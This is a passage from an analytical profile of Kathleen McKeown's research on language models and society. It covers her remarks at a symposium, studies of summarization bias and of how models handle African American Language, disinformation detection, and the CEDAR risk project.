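According to Bernard, McKeown cited Wikipedia as a medium that people distrusted at first but whose strengths, weaknesses and proper uses are now widely known. Bernard paraphrases her and leaves out the question she was answering and any conditions she attached. The Knight First Amendment Institute posted a video of the panel, where readers can check her wording.

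Other speakers made similar comparisons. Arvind Narayanan recalled that the printing press had also caused a crisis of authority. The law professor James Grimmelmann made the more cautious point that nobody could have predicted how the press or Wikipedia would turn out. Fan reports that many panelists expected people who grow up with AI to be better at recognizing its output, but quotes Carl Vondrick, speaking about photographs, rather than McKeown. McKeown's remark fits that optimism, though knowing when to rely on a source is a different skill from spotting a fake.

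Readers learned how to use Wikipedia partly because they can inspect so much of it. An article has footnotes, a public history of edits and sometimes a banner warning that it needs better sources. Everyone sees the same article, so one reader's correction helps the next. A chatbot's answer may have no sources, two people who ask the same question may get different answers, and a correction typed into one chat usually helps nobody else. Chatbots that search the web do add links, which helps, but the user still has to check whether the linked page supports the sentence, the same faithfulness problem McKeown lectures about.

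People also have to notice mistakes to learn from them, and her own research gives some reason to doubt that they do. In the study of Reddit stories, even paid readers who checked every sentence missed many of the unfaithful summaries. Most chatbot users check less carefully. The models also change every few months, so what someone learned from a 2023 model's mistakes may be wrong about a 2026 model.

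The comparison works better if it is about habits, because people can learn to check any name, date or quotation before relying on it without understanding how a model works. Katy Glenn Bass of the Knight Institute warned the symposium against assuming that generative AI will be harder to work through than earlier upheavals in media. Even so, the learning period brings harms, which Narayanan wanted society to share fairly. Camille François, who teaches at Columbia, gave the example of chatbots that give citizens wrong information about voting. If a voter misses an election because of such an error, the public's becoming wiser years later does not help that voter.

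The panel also listed what universities need to study AI for the public good: computing power, shared datasets, access to models for students, and separate models of syntax to which researchers could add vetted content for a particular purpose. Bernard credits the list to the panel as a whole. He was surprised by how little of that day's discussion covered generative AI's effect on public discourse, as opposed to online speech in general, so the video may cover the subject less than the symposium's title suggests.

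### Summaries of opinions from vulnerable groups

That afternoon, McKeown presented the project "Enabling Unbiased Summarization of Opinions from Vulnerable Groups". According to her CV, which gives the last words of the title as "Marginalized Groups", she led the project with Desmond Patton, and it ran through 2024 with $80,000 in seed funding. The programme lists Columbia Engineering and the Knight First Amendment Institute as the funders, but her CV lists the Knight Foundation, a separate philanthropy.

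The programme has no abstract for the project, but an example can illustrate the problem. Suppose a city receives 500 comments on a plan to move a bus stop, and 30 of them are from wheelchair users who could not reach the new one. A summary that reports broad support for the plan would be accurate but would leave out the people the move would hurt most.

The Knight Institute also helped fund the research on summarizing left-wing and right-wing opinion, so that research probably came out of the project. But the American left and right are hardly vulnerable groups, and it is unclear whether the researchers ever tested summaries of the opinions named in the project's title.

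Some later work comes closer to bias against particular people. *AdvSumm* (Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025), which McKeown co-authored, trained summarization models while slightly disturbing their internal representation of the input, to make them less sensitive to misleading cues. This reduced political slant and the models' tendency to assume a person's nationality from their name, without lowering summary quality. An assumed nationality is a hallucination as well as a social bias, and McKeown would class it as an extrinsic error in her lectures because the source doesn't contain it.

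### African American Language

The most detailed evidence from McKeown's group about social harm concerns African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many African Americans use. In "he be running", for example, "be" marks a habitual action. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), Deas, Grieser and colleagues, including McKeown and Patton, compared how well six models handled this variety and what they call White Mainstream English, the kind taught in American schools.

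The texts came from Twitter, Reddit posts and comments, hip-hop lyrics, linguistic interviews and focus groups about grief in Harlem. Four annotators who speak African American Language rewrote each text in mainstream English, keeping the meaning and tone as close as they could. This produced 346 pairs. When annotators rewrote the same text, their versions agreed closely.

In one test, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Flan-T5 translated texts between African American Language and mainstream English. One writer had said that since Red was gone, the writer's head was gone too, and that this was the only thing working. When ChatGPT translated the mainstream version back into African American Language, it changed the last part to the only thing "keepin' me going", which is more hopeful.

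In the other test, GPT-3, BART and T5 had to predict a phrase the researchers had hidden. The researchers scored the models by perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the right answer a lower probability. If the model gives the *n* words of the phrase the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For a two-word phrase with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. If the same phrase in the other variety scores 12, its perplexity is 50% higher.

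Deas and colleagues concluded that the models had more trouble interpreting and producing African American Language. The automatic scores for producing it probably exaggerate the gap, because they are based on comparing the model's translation with the original post, including spellings like "dats thee" that a fluent human translator wouldn't reproduce either. The researchers partly addressed this by having annotators rate a sample for meaning, tone and fit with the intended variety. No annotator rated translations of a text they had rewritten.

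Models also tend to clean up offensive language, so the researchers counted words from a list of offensive terms before and after translation. The original texts averaged 0.33 such words and the human translations 0.25, so some cleaning up is evidently normal when translating between the varieties.

A model that misunderstands African American Language is less useful to the people who speak it, and the researchers worried about this most in health care and counselling. They also warned that a model that understands it well could help the police monitor Black communities. They did not want to build a model that writes in African American Language for users, because a clumsy imitation can reinforce stereotypes.

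Two years later, in *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for a cause in the training data. They examined 12 open collections of mostly English text that developers use to train language models. African American Language made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents, according to the abstract in the ACL's online archive. The researchers also judged that over 25% of the African American Language texts in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, might strike people as inappropriate for a model to produce and might reinforce harmful stereotypes. Most of the automatic filters that developers use to remove bad text were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language.

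The researchers call this underrepresentation relative to the US population. They are surely right, though the population is a rough benchmark because many speakers of African American Language write in mainstream English online. The finding about quality seems more important. If developers collected more of the same kind of text, the models would be trained on more examples of the language, but a good share of them would be caricature.

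The way a user writes may also affect a model's answer. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) found patterns inside language models that resemble the impressions people form of strangers from their language. These patterns helped predict the quality of a model's response and how much it hedged. The models described such impressions inconsistently when asked, so their answers are not a reliable way to tell whether they stereotype users.

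### Deliberate deception

McKeown has also worked on disinformation, though it is not the subject of her lectures. Disinformation is meant to deceive, unlike the accidental misinformation that hallucination produces. *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection* (2022), which she co-wrote, describes a way to train detectors by generating false news articles that contain specific propaganda techniques. Human checkers validated 2,200 of the articles, and detectors trained on them were substantially better at spotting disinformation written by people than detectors trained on earlier kinds of machine-written fake news.

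Propaganda techniques helped with detection because real disinformation has to persuade people. A hallucinated sentence usually lacks such clues, and catching it requires comparing it with the source.

Disinformation can sometimes be checked against a source too. In *ManiTweet*, Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025), again including McKeown, collected about 3,600 pairs of tweets and news articles and tested how well models could find tweets that changed or added to the article's facts. Large language models did poorly, and a small purpose-built model did much better. The task is similar to checking a summary for faithfulness, but tweets are full of opinions, which a checker must not mistake for altered facts.

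### The 2025 award speech

McKeown's lifetime achievement speech in Vienna in July 2025 is a likely place to find her considered views on where the field should go. Searches found summaries of the speech and its published version, "Retrospective and Future Views", but not the full text. In the journal abstract, McKeown says she looks back at her work on language generation, summarization, social media and artwork, and she doesn't mention risks.

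According to a short summary from Columbia University, McKeown calls on universities to balance industry's focus on large language models with work on controllability, interpretability, small models and "ethical, socially impactful research". This is the only account of her advice to the field, the wording is the university's, and some of the views may be her students'. In Young's article, McKeown speaks warmly of projects on controlling language models and on socially useful applications, which gives some support to two of these items, but the article doesn't mention small models.

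Her group's research suggests what she might mean by controllability and interpretability. Controllability is being able to make a model's output follow a stated intention, such as covering every main point on one side of a debate. Interpretability is being able to understand why a model produced a result. For example, in *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2025) studied models that identify a text's author by turning its style into numbers that readers can't interpret. The researchers picked representative points among those numbers and had a language model describe the writing style near each one. People who received these explanations did 20% better on average at identifying authors.

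Small models appeal to universities because they can afford to train them and study how they work. The 2024 panel had asked for more computing power, and using small models is another way to deal with the same shortage. The obvious objection to leaving large models to industry is that findings from small ones may not apply to the much larger systems that most of the public uses.

The summaries don't include McKeown's views on regulation, whether companies should release their strongest models, or how fast they should develop them. "Ethical" research could mean many things, such as paying annotators fairly or refusing military money.

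### The CEDAR grant

McKeown leads a project called "CEDAR: Characterizing, Explaining and Defending Against Risks in LLMs". Her CV lists a budget of $2,110,428 and dates of March 2025 to February 2027. The co-leaders are her Columbia colleagues Julia Hirschberg, Smaranda Muresan, Carl Vondrick and Zhou Yu, with partners at the University of Illinois, the University of Texas at Austin, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and New York University. The CV doesn't list the funder or specify the risks.

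No published result can be confidently tied to CEDAR, though some of McKeown's 2025 papers fit its title. For example, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models can hallucinate even when their training data are good, because well-known facts can crowd out less-known ones. A model trained on many accounts of a famous shipwreck might include details from it when describing a minor grounding.

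The researchers found that the rate of such errors rises linearly with the logarithm of three quantities: how popular the dominant knowledge is, how long it is and how big the model is. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters would therefore add as many percentage points of error as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. This complicates the explanation in McKeown's lecture slides, which is mostly about bad data, because cleaner data wouldn't remove the effect. It also suggests that bigger models are worse in this respect, even if they make fewer errors overall. The researchers proposed a new way of choosing words that improved factual accuracy by 13% to 28% on three tests.

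### Whether her emphasis moved

The titles of McKeown's talks suggest that she moved from speaking about societal problems to speaking about the accuracy of summaries. Her standard lecture from 2018 to 2020 was "Where Natural Language Processing Meets Societal Problems", while her most common title in 2023 and 2024 was about errors in summaries. The biography for her July 2020 keynote, *Rewriting the Past*, described her research as focused on "the use of data for societal problems".

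That phrase describes language technology as a tool for dealing with problems that exist without it, such as a hurricane or a death in the family. Harm that the technology itself may cause is a separate subject with a different history in her work. The table draws on her CV and the studies above.

| Years | Work | Relation to society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999–2004 | Search and summarization of medical information for patient care | Tool for a social problem |
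| 2014–2017 | Describing disasters and their personal toll | Tool |
| 2020–2024 | "Semantic Information Defender", part of a US defence programme on falsified media | Tool, against deception by others |
| 2021–2025 | Recognizing how Black people express grief online | Tool |
| 2023 | Tests of how models handle African American Language | Harm from the technology |
| 2024 | Unbiased summaries of vulnerable groups' opinions | Mostly harm from the technology |
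| 2025 | African American Language in training data | Harm from the technology |
| 2025–2027 | CEDAR | Harm from the technology |

Her interest in society is much older than ChatGPT. She sat on the editorial board of the *Free Speech Journal* from 1996 to 1999. Her research on harm from language models looks newer, becoming prominent in 2023, but it seems to have grown out of her earlier research on society. The tests of African American Language used transcripts from focus groups on grief in Harlem, and three of the four leaders of the grief project, McKeown, Patton and the linguist Jessi Grieser, helped write the paper on those tests. Researchers who use software to recognize grief in someone's posts soon find out whether the software can process the language of the posts.

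The categories partly overlap. A summary of political opinion can reduce hostility between two sides or misrepresent one of them. Software that identifies authors could expose a dissident as well as a propagandist. McKeown's CV lists a $2.6 million project for a US intelligence research agency that covers both identifying authors and protecting their privacy.

Grants and papers are also weak evidence of what McKeown tells audiences. Hosts often ask for a particular lecture, and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 many presumably wanted to hear why chatbots make things up. In April 2025, a month after CEDAR began, she lectured at Princeton on hallucination in summaries.
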